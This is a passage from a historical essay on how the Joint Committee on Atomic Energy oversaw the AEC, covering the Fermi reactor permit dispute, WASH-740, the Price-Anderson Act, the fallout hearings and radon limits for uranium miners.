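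The regulators also depended on the promotional side of the agency for much of their knowledge. The Division of Reactor Development, which existed to produce new reactors, ran the safety experiments. In one series at the AEC's test station in Idaho, engineers deliberately let a small reactor's power surge until part of its core melted. They learned that steam from the surge helped shut the reaction down. Price's staff could ask for information from such work but had no control over what the division studied.

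An early rule on nuclear fuel suggests that some of the pressure for light regulation came from inside the AEC. Price's first draft required companies to keep double-entry accounts of their fuel, measure shipments and take physical inventories. In February 1955 Libby and Murray objected that these requirements were too exacting, and the next draft dropped them. Price now argued that the fuel was so valuable that companies would guard it in their own interest. He did not mind if they kept records "on the back of an envelope", so long as inspectors could see them. Strauss pointed out that a foreign enemy might gather enough fuel to make a weapon, but the rule went through.

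The AEC held its conferences with industry about the new rules in March, a month after Libby and Murray had objected. The first push to relax this rule came from inside the agency, although the commissioners may already have known what companies would say. Industry did have an early say on other rules. Several company groups reviewed the main reactor regulation before the AEC published it for public comment in April.

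### Why the utilities held back

Few electricity companies hurried to build nuclear plants after the act took effect. These plants were certain to cost more to build and run than plants burning fossil fuels, at least at first. The American Management Association concluded from a 1957 symposium that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. Strauss had said in 1954 that nuclear electricity could become "too cheap to meter", but Mazuzan and Walker interpret this as a long-range hope. Companies also worried about liability for an accident too large for private insurers to cover, which Congress addressed in the Price-Anderson Act.

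At the Joint Committee's hearings in early 1955, Holifield complained that the same industrial groups that had "beat tom-toms" for private enterprise were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

In January 1955 the AEC announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program to attract companies. It waived its fuel-loan charges for seven years, offered free research in its laboratories, and paid companies a fixed sum for other research on their designs. Companies had to cover any overrun themselves, and the AEC could share the results with their competitors. The AEC was willing to support many designs because nobody yet knew which would work best.

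| Round | Main terms | Results |
|---|---|---|
| First, January 1955 | Free use of fuel, free laboratory work and fixed payments for research; companies pay for their plants | Four proposals, including a pressurized-water plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, and a fast-breeder reactor from a group led by Detroit Edison |
| Second, September 1955 | AEC pays for and owns small reactors of 5 to 40 megawatts; utilities supply the rest of the plant | Seven proposals but only two contracts, at Elk River, Minnesota, and Piqua, Ohio |
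| Third, January 1957 | Terms similar to the first round, for advanced designs | Several plants, including Big Rock Point, Michigan, and Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania |

The AEC held the second round in response to small utilities, many of them publicly owned, that could not afford the terms of the first. The 1954 act barred the AEC from directly subsidizing the construction of private reactors, but the agency could pay for an entire reactor if it kept ownership. Most of these utilities still considered the risk too great. A Nebraska project from the first round went ahead only after the AEC agreed to own its reactor too.

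Some large companies needed less help. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago withdrew its group's proposal from the first round and built its Dresden plant without research aid from the AEC. Consolidated Edison of New York also stayed out of the programme when it built Indian Point, because its managers disliked government intrusion. On the whole, however, the government had to recruit companies, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of an industry capturing its regulator. The equipment manufacturers had more to gain than the utilities, and the government's initiative is weaker evidence about how much influence they had.

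### Gore-Holifield and the question of who should build

By 1956 the Democrats on the Joint Committee thought private companies were moving too slowly and concentrating on too few designs. Holifield and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee proposed a bill directing the AEC to build and operate several different prototype reactors itself, in addition to the demonstration programme. Gore called the contest with Britain and the Soviet Union "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". Strauss and the Eisenhower administration opposed the bill. Strauss told the committee that the existing programme was achieving much more than anyone could reasonably have expected in 1954.

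The committee approved the bill with little Republican support. On 12 July the Senate passed it with 49 votes in favour. In the House, Cole offered amendments that would have made it harmless to the administration, but the Republican whip, Charles Halleck, feared that a conference with the Senate would revive it. On 24 July the House voted 203 to 191 to kill the bill by sending it back to the committee. Republicans won with the help of Democrats from coal-mining states, who opposed nuclear power altogether. The next morning Eisenhower told Republican leaders that he would have vetoed the bill.

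The Democrats had used the accident insurance bill, which industry badly wanted, as leverage for the Gore-Holifield bill. John McCormack, the House Democratic floor leader, warned that defeating Gore-Holifield could delay insurance for "what we call the big fellows". After the vote, the Democrats refused to bring up the insurance bill, despite letters from Eisenhower to both chambers, and it lapsed for that session.

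The Joint Committee's majority was pressing the AEC for more reactors and pressing companies to accept the government as a competitor, which a committee serving the reactor industry would hardly have done. The companies and the administration wanted to keep construction in private hands. Yet apart from the coal-state Democrats, both sides wanted nuclear power to expand, and neither gave the House a reason to ask whether that expansion should wait.

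Holifield argued for government-owned reactors partly on safety grounds. In a dissent from the insurance bill that summer, he wrote that it was too early to place reactors near cities and that the government should build them at isolated sites until engineers knew more. His proposal might have reduced the danger to the public, but it would also have left the AEC to regulate reactors that it owned.

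The Joint Committee kept pressing the AEC after losing the vote on the House floor. In January 1957 the AEC announced the third round of the demonstration programme, which Mazuzan and Walker describe as a response to growing pressure from the committee. The AEC also relaxed the terms of the second round after committee members complained about the delays. The committee was now helping to decide the pace and terms of a programme it was supposed to review, so if the programme did badly, its members would have to criticize decisions they had demanded.

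### Strauss, McCone and the annual bill

The quarrel with Strauss was partly about information. He was the President's special adviser on atomic energy as well as the AEC's chairman, so he had access to information that the other four commissioners did not. The committee's 1954 bill called the chairman the AEC's "principal officer", and Murray warned that this could lead to a one-man commission. The committee changed the title to "official spokesman" and gave every commissioner equal authority and full access to information. Strauss remained the President's adviser. The AEC had to keep the committee informed of the commission's activities, but it was much less clear that this duty covered what its chairman discussed with the President.

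John McCone succeeded Strauss in 1958 and tried to repair relations with the committee by offering it more of what it had asked Strauss for. When he presented a more vigorous programme for nuclear power, Time reported hopes of an "era of good feeling" after the "long battles" of the Strauss years. But McCone also called the programme of the past five years a good one, which drew an immediate retort from Gore.

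The annual authorization bill, at first limited to construction, had meanwhile given the committee more control over the AEC's plans. Members could use it to add projects as well as to reject them. Voteview's *84th Congress > Senate > Vote 63* shows that in June 1955 Hickenlooper came within one vote of adding money for a nuclear-powered merchant ship. In the next Congress, according to Voteview, the bill the House passed also covered research assistance for atomic power plants, which gave the committee a say in subsidies to private companies as well as in government construction.

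The dispute over public power extended to these bills too. In 1961 Hickenlooper tried to remove $95 million for a generating plant at the Hanford plutonium works and lost 54 to 36 (Voteview, *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 97*). Annual authorization forced the AEC to defend its spending before a committee that knew the subject well, but it also gave that committee a part in shaping the programme.

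### Disagreements about safety

The Joint Committee fought the AEC over ownership, pace and information, but much less over safety. Those fights make the committee look like a severe overseer, though they are little evidence of whether it checked the AEC on safety.

The committee sometimes insisted on stricter rules. In May 1954 Strauss, the AEC's chairman, asked it not to require the AEC to license the people who ran reactors, because he preferred to hold the plant's management responsible. Representative Carl Hinshaw replied that operating a reactor could be "a rather dangerous thing to do", and that the AEC should examine operators' knowledge first. Senator John Bricker added that a mistake with a lever might affect a whole community. Strauss gave way, and the requirement went into the act. The following April the industry groups that advised the AEC still opposed it, and Strauss suggested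 asking Congress to repeal it, but Price dissuaded him.

Members also wanted applicants to prove they had enough money, because a company short of funds might take shortcuts in construction. But at the first annual hearings on the industry, in early 1955, they repeatedly urged the AEC to keep its licensing rules simple and process applications quickly. Kenneth Nichols, then the AEC's general manager, told the commissioners that the aim was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible", and that most of the committee seemed to agree.

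The committee was also poorly placed to judge individual reactors. The AEC treated its staff's safety analyses and the ACRS's reports as internal documents, and it met applicants in private. Members of the public could ordinarily seek a hearing only after the agency had issued a construction permit. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the AEC did not routinely tell even the Joint Committee what its safety reviewers had recommended. The agency could therefore approve a reactor without the committee knowing that the experts had doubts, even though the committee had a legal right to be "fully and currently informed" and fought Strauss for years over control of the programme.

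## 1956–1963: The Fermi reactor, accident insurance and the first regulatory reforms

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, asked the AEC for permission to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie. The site lay in farming country, but Detroit was 29 miles to the north and Toledo 30 miles to the south. PRDC named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

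### A reactor without a prototype

The Fermi reactor, a fast breeder, was the most technically demanding design in the first round of the AEC's demonstration programme. Most power reactors use water to slow the neutrons that split uranium nuclei. A fast breeder does not slow them, and it uses the spare ones to turn the common form of uranium, a poor fuel, into plutonium. It can therefore produce at least as much fuel as it burns. Liquid sodium carries the heat away well at low pressure, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

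In a stable reactor the chain reaction weakens as the core gets hotter, so a surge in power tends to correct itself. Tests on a small experimental breeder in Idaho had shown that under some conditions the reaction could strengthen instead. On 29 November 1955 scientists there ran an experiment they knew might melt the core. After a misunderstanding over signals, the operator began a slow shutdown instead of a fast one, and part of the core melted within two seconds.

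The AEC was planning a larger, 15-megawatt experimental breeder but did not expect to run it before 1959. Cisler hoped to start his own 100-megawatt plant in 1959 or 1960, too soon to learn much from the AEC's reactor.

The ACRS, the AEC's panel of outside experts, said in a letter of 6 June 1956 that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. It doubted that the AEC's research would provide that information on PRDC's schedule. It also wanted evidence that the containment building would survive if melted fuel fell together and restarted the chain reaction.

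The members all agreed on the letter, but some were more worried than others. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the panel's work on fast reactors, was "about 95%" confident that experiments would settle the doubts, but he put some colleagues' confidence "as low as 50%". The lack of a prototype troubled Brooks most. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that some could be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that nevertheless affected safety.

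The ACRS was a check on both the company, whose design it considered unproven, and the AEC, whose research it considered too slow. But it could only advise. Brooks thought the panel should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide what chance of an accident to accept, given the programme's national importance. The AEC was therefore responsible both for the programme and for weighing the danger against it.

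### How the doubts got out

The letter might have stayed inside the AEC if not for a dispute over money. In late June a House appropriations subcommittee under Clarence Cannon of Missouri, a supporter of publicly owned power, was reviewing the AEC's request for $55 million in extra research funds. On 28 June Cannon complained that private companies were making little progress. The AEC had not yet decided whether to permit PRDC's reactor, but its chairman, Strauss, replied that PRDC had already spent $8 million and that he intended to attend its groundbreaking on 8 August.

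Commissioner Thomas Murray testified the next day. The subcommittee had cut the request to $15 million, and he read out the ACRS's conclusions to show why the AEC needed the rest. He also went to see Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee. According to Anderson's memoirs, Murray feared that the AEC "intended to ignore the signs of danger". Mazuzan and Walker think Murray's hostility to Strauss probably influenced him too.

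The Joint Committee had a legal right to be "fully and currently informed", but it learned of the warning from a dissenting commissioner who was quarrelling with his chairman and had shared it with a rival committee. This was fire-alarm oversight, and only someone inside the agency could have raised the alarm, because the AEC treated the letter as an internal document.

Anderson demanded a copy of the letter on 9 July. The other commissioners, meeting without Murray, worried about setting a precedent. They sent the letter on 13 July and asked the committee to keep it "administratively confidential". The committee sent it back the same day. Anderson then told Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, what it contained, but the AEC refused to give Williams a copy.

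Harold Price, the AEC's head of licensing, had already given PRDC the letter in mid-June, before Congress or the state had heard of it. When the commissioners learned of this in October, they published the letter and admitted that asking the committee for confidentiality had been a mistake.

### The permit and the unions

Price's staff agreed with the ACRS that nobody could yet be sure the reactor would be safe, but expected PRDC and the AEC to solve the problems before it ran. The company had strengthened its application in July with a programme of experiments, many of which the ACRS had recommended. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Murray voted against it after the ACRS chairman confirmed that the panel's views had not changed.

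Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit until it was satisfied that a reactor met reasonable safety requirements, but said that waiting in this case "might delay a very important program". Murray asked for the press release to mention that the vote was not unanimous, but his colleagues refused.

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings when it issued the permit on 4 August. Holifield called on the President to have it rescinded. Neither man could revoke it himself, and at a meeting in Holifield's office that day they ruled out legal action by the Joint Committee as unrealistic and probably illegal. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, told a union official that his staff could give informal technical help if the unions challenged the permit. Anderson urged Walter Reuther, leader of the United Automobile Workers, to challenge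 it. On 31 August Reuther's union and two others asked the AEC for a hearing.

The politicians and the unions had motives besides safety. Eleven days before the permit, the House had killed the Gore-Holifield bill, which the unions supported and which provided for government-owned reactors, and an election was approaching. One of Reuther's officials wrote to him that the time was "ripe to expose" the permit as proof that Strauss would relax safety to show that private enterprise could build reactors. Reuther publicly supported nuclear power throughout the case. Still, the committee was now helping outsiders challenge the agency, which does not fit the description of the two as partners in a closed subgovernment.

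The AEC granted the hearing but let construction continue. It borrowed an examiner from another agency and assigned separate staff to the case, so that those who appeared at the hearing would not also advise the commissioners on their decision. But it also made the unions' task harder. Price wrote to the AEC's employees that they could testify voluntarily only for the agency, and he warned its consultants that testifying for anyone else might break conflict-of-interest laws. No nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Their lawyers, most of whom had no security clearance, asked for 73 secret documents. The AEC refused them access but declassified 58 of the documents in whole or in part.

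The hearing ran from January to August 1957. Under questioning from Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, four ACRS members stood by their letter of the previous June. Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised PRDC, testified that engineers could vary the reactor's power at low levels and safely detect any instability long before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict of the ACRS agreed that such tests could work, but wanted scientists to establish the cause of the Idaho instability before anyone tried them at Lagoona Beach.

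During the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help, and to waive its fuel charges for up to five years. Sigal called the agency's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". He and Reuther took their complaint to the Joint Committee, which refused to authorize the first $1.5 million and proposed spending the same sum on fast-breeder research in the AEC's own laboratories. This was the closest the committee came to a direct penalty over the Fermi reactor. It cost the company a subsidy but did not halt construction.

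Strauss protested that PRDC was entitled to the subsidy because it had already spent "very substantial sums" in reliance on the AEC's promise. When the AEC finally confirmed the permit in May 1959, it had to answer the unions' argument that a large investment would create irresistible pressure to let the plant run. The commissioners called the idea "quite absurd", saying that PRDC was taking the risk knowingly. Yet Strauss had used the company's spending as an argument for favouring it, although he was asking for a subsidy rather than an operating licence.

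### The courts

In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal. The majority held that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation, and that it needed compelling reasons to allow one near so many people. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, described the effect as "substantial legal restrictions" on private reactor development. PRDC obtained a stay of the ruling and kept building.

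A year later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion accepted the AEC's view that it could wait to make a definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. He reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve existing problems during construction. The court reviewed whether the AEC had followed the law and did not examine whether the reactor was safe.

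Brennan also took the Joint Committee's conduct as a sign that Congress accepted the two-step licensing procedure, because the committee had criticized other aspects of the case but had never proposed changing the procedure. Anderson had objected when the government made the same argument in its brief. He told the Solicitor General, Archibald Cox, that the committee had kept quiet only because the case was before the courts. Cox replied that, as he remembered it, Ramey, the committee's staff director, had said Congress would have to amend the law to allow two-step licensing if the AEC lost on that point. If Cox was right, Ramey wanted to keep the procedure under which the AEC had issued the permit.

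In his dissent in the same case, Justice William Douglas argued from the text of the 1954 act. The act required a safety finding only in its section on licence applications, and it treated a construction permit as a licence. The section on construction permits had no safety standard of its own, so if the AEC did not apply the general standard before construction, it would postpone the finding until the plant was finished. By then, Douglas wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant" rather than the public.

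The reactor started in August 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising its power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies melted. The containment worked and nobody was hurt. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

The accident does not settle who was right in 1956. The ACRS had feared a meltdown, and one occurred, but the instability that most worried the panel did not cause it. The building contained the accident, as PRDC had promised, though the reactor was at low power and the melting was limited. Brooks's warning about trivial details has held up best, since the zirconium came from a part that the designers had added late as an extra safety measure.

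### WASH-740

In July 1956 Anderson asked the AEC for a full study of the damage a reactor accident might cause. The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which delivered *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* in March 1957. The report became known by its document number, WASH-740.

The Brookhaven team imagined a typical reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, beside a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city. The reactor had a containment building and stood 2,000 feet from the plant's boundary. The imagined accident came after 180 days of operation, when the fuel had built up nearly its full stock of fission products.

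If the containment held, the team expected no injuries outside the plant, only the cost of evacuation and of temporarily unusable land. If all the iodine and certain gases escaped, along with 1 per cent of the strontium, between 2 and 900 people would die. In the worst case, half of all the fission products would escape, which could kill up to 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause about $7 billion in property damage. With favourable weather, the same release might kill nobody and cause only $500,000 in damage.

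The study deliberately set no upper limit on the damage, and stated that extreme conditions could make it worse than those upper figures. It did not estimate harm to the plant or its workers. The likelihood of any of these accidents could not be calculated. The few experts willing to guess put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, numbers with "no demonstrable basis in fact".

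The authors nevertheless used the most pessimistic guess to estimate the risk to an ordinary American. Suppose that 100 reactors are running and that each major accident kills 3,000 people. The average number of deaths per year is then

100 × (1/100,000) × 3,000 = 3

An average of three deaths a year in a population of about 170 million is a chance of roughly one in 57 million per person per year, close to the report's figure of one in 50 million. The report compared this with a one in 5,000 chance of dying in a car accident. But the average here represents an accident that would kill 3,000 people at once, about once in a thousand years. At a hearing in 1956, when Anderson wondered aloud why such an unlikely accident needed insurance, Senator Henry Jackson had pointed out that a low probability would not reduce the damage if the accident happened.

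WASH-740 was frank for a report from an agency with a duty to promote reactors. The AEC published it, but did not publish the 1965 update. The AEC probably would not have commissioned the study when it did without Anderson's request, so in this case the committee's oversight produced information that the public could use against both the committee and the AEC.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Anderson had wanted the study because of a problem with insurance. American insurers had formed three pools that could together offer about $60 million of cover for each nuclear plant. They had never offered any other industry more than $15 million. The reactor companies still thought $60 million was too little. In March 1957 Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago unless Congress passed a law to protect it.

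The AEC and the committee wanted the government to cover damage above the private insurance, but they disagreed about how much. The AEC's staff proposed unlimited cover because they saw no realistic way to choose a limit and wanted the public to receive full compensation. Anderson, a former insurance executive, doubted that Congress would sign "a blank check" and settled on $500 million. Mazuzan and Walker found that the figure came from Ramey, who had no hard evidence for it and picked the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars. The commissioners dropped their objection because they wanted a bill quickly.

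The AEC, though it promoted the industry, had argued for unlimited cover, which would have given the public more protection than the committee would accept. Unlimited cover would also have suited the companies, so the AEC was not choosing between them and the public. The committee's limit protected the companies from ruin just as well, but left victims to bear any losses above it.

Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. (The Price in the name is Representative Melvin Price, not the AEC's Harold Price.) The owner of a large reactor had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. The act capped the combined liability of everyone involved, including the reactor's designers and suppliers, at the total of $560 million. If the damage was greater, Congress could vote further relief but did not have to.

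| Estimate | Property damage | Share of the highest figure that $560 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, June 1956: 100-megawatt plant, full release | $130–600 million | 93% |
| AEC, June 1956: 200-megawatt plant, full release | $180–900 million | 62% |
| WASH-740, March 1957: 50% release | $0.5 million to about $7 billion | 8% |

In WASH-740's worst case, property damage would have exceeded the fund by $6.44 billion, and property owners would have had to share the fund with the injured and the families of the dead. The committee already had the study when it approved the final bill in May, but it kept the $500 million figure. Holifield was the only member to dissent.

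The act also weakened a possible check on the industry. Insurers had strong reasons to care about safety, but with their exposure limited to $60 million, they had no financial reason to study accidents that would cause more damage than that. In 1955 a group of insurance executives had told the AEC that stringent standards and a panel like the ACRS were "absolutely necessary" to make reactors insurable. Insurers also priced the risk warily. The lowest annual premium for an extra $1 million of cover on a power reactor was $1,000, which would break even, before expenses, if the insurer paid out once in a thousand years. The most pessimistic expert guess in WASH-740 for the likelihood of a major release was a hundred times lower. However, the premium was not a considered estimate of the danger, since the insurers had little data and promised to return much of the money after ten years if losses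 were small.

### The committee's reforms

After the AEC issued the Fermi permit, Anderson ordered a study of how the agency licensed reactors. David Toll, a lawyer on the committee's staff, carried it out under Ramey's supervision. Toll asked for the ACRS's reports on two other reactors, and the AEC refused at first. It agreed at the end of 1956, after Vance argued that people already thought the agency too secretive. The AEC insisted, however, that it was not setting a precedent.

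The AEC also tried to make legislation unnecessary. In December it began announcing permits and publishing a staff memorandum on safety before issuing them, so that anyone affected could ask for a hearing first. Strauss wrote to Anderson that no change in the law was needed. Harold Price thought that publishing safety reports would make them less candid. He and the AEC's general counsel also argued against a separate regulatory agency, repeating the old worry that engineers were scarce and adding that the new agency's staff would lose daily contact with the people who knew most about reactors.

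Anderson did not accept the case for secrecy. On 21 March 1957 he introduced a bill to make the ACRS a statutory body of up to 15 members. The bill would require the ACRS to review every power reactor and publish its report, and the AEC to hold a public hearing on every application. The AEC opposed these changes but badly wanted the insurance law, so Anderson combined the two in one bill, which became law.

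The new law barred the AEC from withholding ACRS letters like the one of June 1956. The AEC could still overrule the ACRS, but only in public. Congress left regulation and promotion together in the AEC. Toll had concluded that the arguments against creating a new agency were stronger at the time than they would be once nuclear power was commercial.

In 1961 the committee's staff published a second study of AEC regulation. They again preferred reform within the AEC to a new agency, and recommended a licensing board with technical experts among its members. That March the AEC moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who also ran the development programmes. Harold Price became director of regulation and reported directly to the five commissioners. He had considered a similar arrangement in 1956 and advised against it as inefficient. The change gave the regulators more independence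 from the reactor developers, but the commissioners were still responsible for both regulation and development.

### A check or a repair?

There is a good case that the committee acted as a real check on the AEC. It forced the agency to release documents, encouraged a lawsuit against it, withheld money from its largest experimental project with industry and imposed rules the commissioners had opposed. A committee that only wanted reactors built quickly would have had little reason to publicize the ACRS's doubts about one of them.

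The reforms can also be seen as a way to restore public confidence so that the programme could continue. Toll listed greater confidence in the AEC among the benefits of reform, along with more objective reviews and more attention to safety. General Electric and two of the insurance pools supported Anderson's ACRS bill, so at least part of the industry did not expect it to do much harm. Anderson assured the Senate that he did not mean the bill as a criticism of the AEC's staff.

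Both accounts predict more openness, so the publication of ACRS reports does not show which is right. The committee's actions when caution threatened to slow construction are more useful evidence. It cut PRDC's subsidy but did not ask Congress to stop the reactor or to require a full safety finding before construction. It kept the liability cap after seeing WASH-740. In 1962, when the industry found the compulsory hearings slow, Congress kept the automatic hearing before construction but required one before an operating licence only if someone asked for it. On this evidence, the committee was a real check on how the AEC made decisions but a much weaker one on how fast it approved reactors.

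Anderson probably saw no conflict between these aims, since he could believe that nuclear power needed both safe reactors and public trust to succeed. But the committee was poorly placed to notice if the aims did conflict. In 1962 President Kennedy appointed Ramey, who had supervised the committee's investigation of the AEC, as one of the AEC's five commissioners.

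## 1957–1971: Radiation disputes and the reactor boom

### The fallout hearings

Fallout is the radioactive debris that returns to earth after a nuclear explosion. It became a public worry in the United States after 1954, when an American bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. By May 1957, 52 per cent of Americans polled thought fallout was a real danger. The AEC was in an awkward position because it built and tested the bombs and also informed the public about their health effects.

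That spring the Joint Committee set up a subcommittee on radiation under Chet Holifield. In its announcement of 18 April, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1957) said the hearings would cover the whole fallout cycle and would be open to public witnesses. The committee also planned the hearings with the AEC. In a letter of 3 May to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, it mentioned that the two staffs had already discussed arrangements for AEC witnesses at some length.

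According to Mazuzan and Walker, the scientists who testified argued most about whether there was a threshold, a dose below which radiation did no harm to the person exposed. They agreed there was none for genetic damage but were divided about leukaemia and other cancers. If a threshold existed, fallout at 1957 levels might give nobody cancer. If not, every dose added a little risk, which across a whole population could mean many deaths. A. H. Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, made this point against AEC officials who compared fallout with driving or swimming. He added that people accepted those risks voluntarily but had no say over fallout.

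Ralph Lapp, a physicist who wrote for the general public, reminded the subcommittee that in 1955 an AEC spokesman had claimed fallout would have to increase a millionfold to cause harm. Walter Selove, speaking for the Federation of American Scientists, praised the AEC's measurements but thought that an agency responsible for developing weapons would be inclined to understate their dangers.

Willard Libby, the only scientist among the commissioners, answered for the AEC. He conceded that secrecy had delayed some data and that biological research lagged behind physical research, but he denied that the agency had misled anyone. Holifield was not convinced, and wrote in the *Saturday Review* that the AEC seemed to have a "party line" of playing down fallout. Within two years the committee had distributed about 20,000 copies of the transcripts.

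The nuclear powers tested heavily in 1958 before suspending their tests that autumn, and fallout reached new peaks. Early in 1959 some Minnesota wheat exceeded the recommended limit for strontium-90, a fission product that lodges in bone. On 21 March Clinton Anderson, who was chairing the Joint Committee again, released two letters the government had classified. In one, General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department told the committee that fallout stayed in the stratosphere for about two years, not seven as the AEC had estimated. He also thought more strontium-90 was landing on the United States than anywhere else. In the other, Libby estimated four years and questioned Loper's second claim.

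Libby said that the time fallout spent in the air made only a slight difference to the hazard. That was defensible for the total amount of strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years, so about 95 per cent of it remains after two years in the air and 85 per cent after seven. But a faster descent puts more strontium-90 into the next few harvests and gives short-lived fission products less time to decay before they reach the ground.

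Holifield's second round of hearings, in May 1959, was gentler on the AEC. He had come to think that existing fallout was no significant threat and that Soviet propaganda had exaggerated the danger, though further testing still worried him. The AEC opened more of its files, including figures on the fission energy released by American, British and Soviet tests. Scientists now agreed that fallout was heaviest in the Northern Hemisphere. Lester Machta of the Weather Bureau had suggested an uneven pattern in 1957, but Libby had disputed it. Most witnesses still agreed with the AEC that existing levels were not a major hazard, so the committee had corrected the agency's overconfidence more than its conclusions.

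The Public Health Service posed a greater threat to the AEC's authority. In March 1959 a committee advising the service's head, the surgeon general, called it unwise for one agency to both promote and regulate atomic energy. It recommended giving the service "ultimate authority" over radiation safety, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to do so. President Eisenhower's budget office was reluctant to leave the future of radiation to officials whose main concern was public health. In August Eisenhower instead created the Federal Radiation Council to recommend exposure limits. Its members included the AEC's chairman, John McCone, and several cabinet secretaries. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare took over the job of explaining fallout data to the public. McCone told his staff that none of these changes would affect the AEC's activities.

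Critics of the AEC now had a public forum in Congress and a second official source of information about fallout, but no outside agency could overrule the AEC on radiation from its own programmes.

In 1960 the council adopted the limits that expert bodies had already recommended. Radiation workers could receive an average of 5 rem a year (a rem is a unit of dose that accounts for biological effect). The annual limit was 0.5 rem for an individual member of the public and about 0.17 rem for the average across the whole population.

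### The uranium miners

In 1948 the AEC promised to buy all the uranium ore that American mines could produce, at a guaranteed price. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work on the Colorado Plateau. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products ("radon daughters") cling to dust and stay in the lungs. ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter in a presidential committee's 1995 report on radiation experiments, shows how early the government knew of the danger. Researchers had identified lung cancer among Central European miners in 1879. When American officials began measuring radon in western mines, they found higher levels than in the European mines. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley showed that radon daughters made the dose to the lungs 76 times larger than previously calculated, enough to explain the European deaths.

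Ventilation could have removed most of the hazard. Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist in the AEC's New York office, recommended writing health requirements into the ore contracts, as his office did for beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs. AEC headquarters replied that it had no authority over health in the mines, and when the New York office persisted, headquarters moved uranium buying to Washington. In January 1956 an AEC official told the agency's biology advisers that the tentative decision was to "sit tight" and let the states act. The Public Health Service was already studying the miners, but it needed the owners' permission to enter the mines and had agreed not to alarm the men.

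The Joint Committee knew about the problem by March 1959, when a Public Health Service official testified that the miners faced dangerous radiation and an excessive death rate. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury, 1998), by the Labor Department's historian, recounts what followed from the department's viewpoint. In 1960 the Public Health Service reported that veteran miners had about five times the expected rate of lung cancer. *Time* reported that half the uranium mines in Colorado and Arizona had four to five times the official safe level of radiation, and that one mine had more than 150 times that level. The AEC began to enforce precautions in mines that it leased to private operators, and radon levels there fell sharply within ten months. Other mines had no enforceable federal limit until 1967.

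On 9 March that year, Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz read in the *Washington Post* about John Morrill, a uranium miner who was dying of lung cancer. Wirtz asked what his department could do and learned that a 1936 law let it regulate working conditions at firms supplying the government, which included virtually every uranium mine.

The Federal Radiation Council was already debating a limit, which it measured in working level months (WLM). A working level is a fixed concentration of radon daughters in the air, and a miner who breathes it for a month's working hours receives 1 WLM. Twelve months at 0.3 of a working level therefore give

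0.3 × 12 = 3.6 WLM

| Annual limit | Supporters in 1967 |
|---|---|
| 36 WLM | Mining companies, as the level they considered feasible |
| 12 WLM | The council's technical staff and the White House science office |
| 4 WLM | Unions and the Labor Department's representative on the council |
| 3.6 WLM | Wirtz, in his own order |

On 4 May the council split three to three over the Labor Department's proposal. It tied again on the AEC's suggestion of a compulsory limit of 12 WLM and a voluntary goal of 4 WLM. Wirtz had expected a deadlock. The next day he announced a limit of 3.6 WLM, to take full effect after 18 months, without waiting for the Joint Committee's hearings on 9 May.

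Holifield attacked the order relentlessly. He "congratulated" Wirtz on so quickly settling a question that members had studied for 20 years, and he agreed with the mine operators that they would struggle to comply. When Senator John Pastore worried that closing mines would endanger military supplies, Wirtz replied that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara supported the standard. The sessions, recorded in the Joint Committee's *Radiation Exposure of Uranium Miners* (1967), continued at intervals until August. MacLaury notes that some other members became more sympathetic, and the AEC seemed willing to accept 3.6 WLM if the government phased it in over two or three years. Holifield, the committee's best-known member, remained opposed and was less flexible on this question than the agency he oversaw.

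Wirtz issued his final order in June. By August inspectors had visited most of the mines and found that the majority exceeded even 12 WLM. The Johnson administration relaxed the limit slightly, to 4 WLM, and postponed it. After another delay under President Nixon, the limit took effect in July 1971.

Holifield had reason to call the evidence weak. Wirtz claimed that miners exposed to 3.6 WLM a year ran no more risk of lung cancer than anyone else. But a 1994 analysis of eleven studies, cited by ACHRE, found that the risk rose roughly in proportion to exposure, so even Wirtz's limit probably left miners at some extra risk. By 1990 lung cancer had killed 410 of the 4,100 miners in the health service's study, compared with about 75 expected deaths.

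Wirtz could act because his power came from a labour law outside the Joint Committee's field. The states could have acted sooner, but most enforced their rules late or poorly. The courts gave the miners no compensation. In 1984 a federal judge found that their case "cries for redress" but ruled that the government was immune from their suit.

### Who wrote the siting rules

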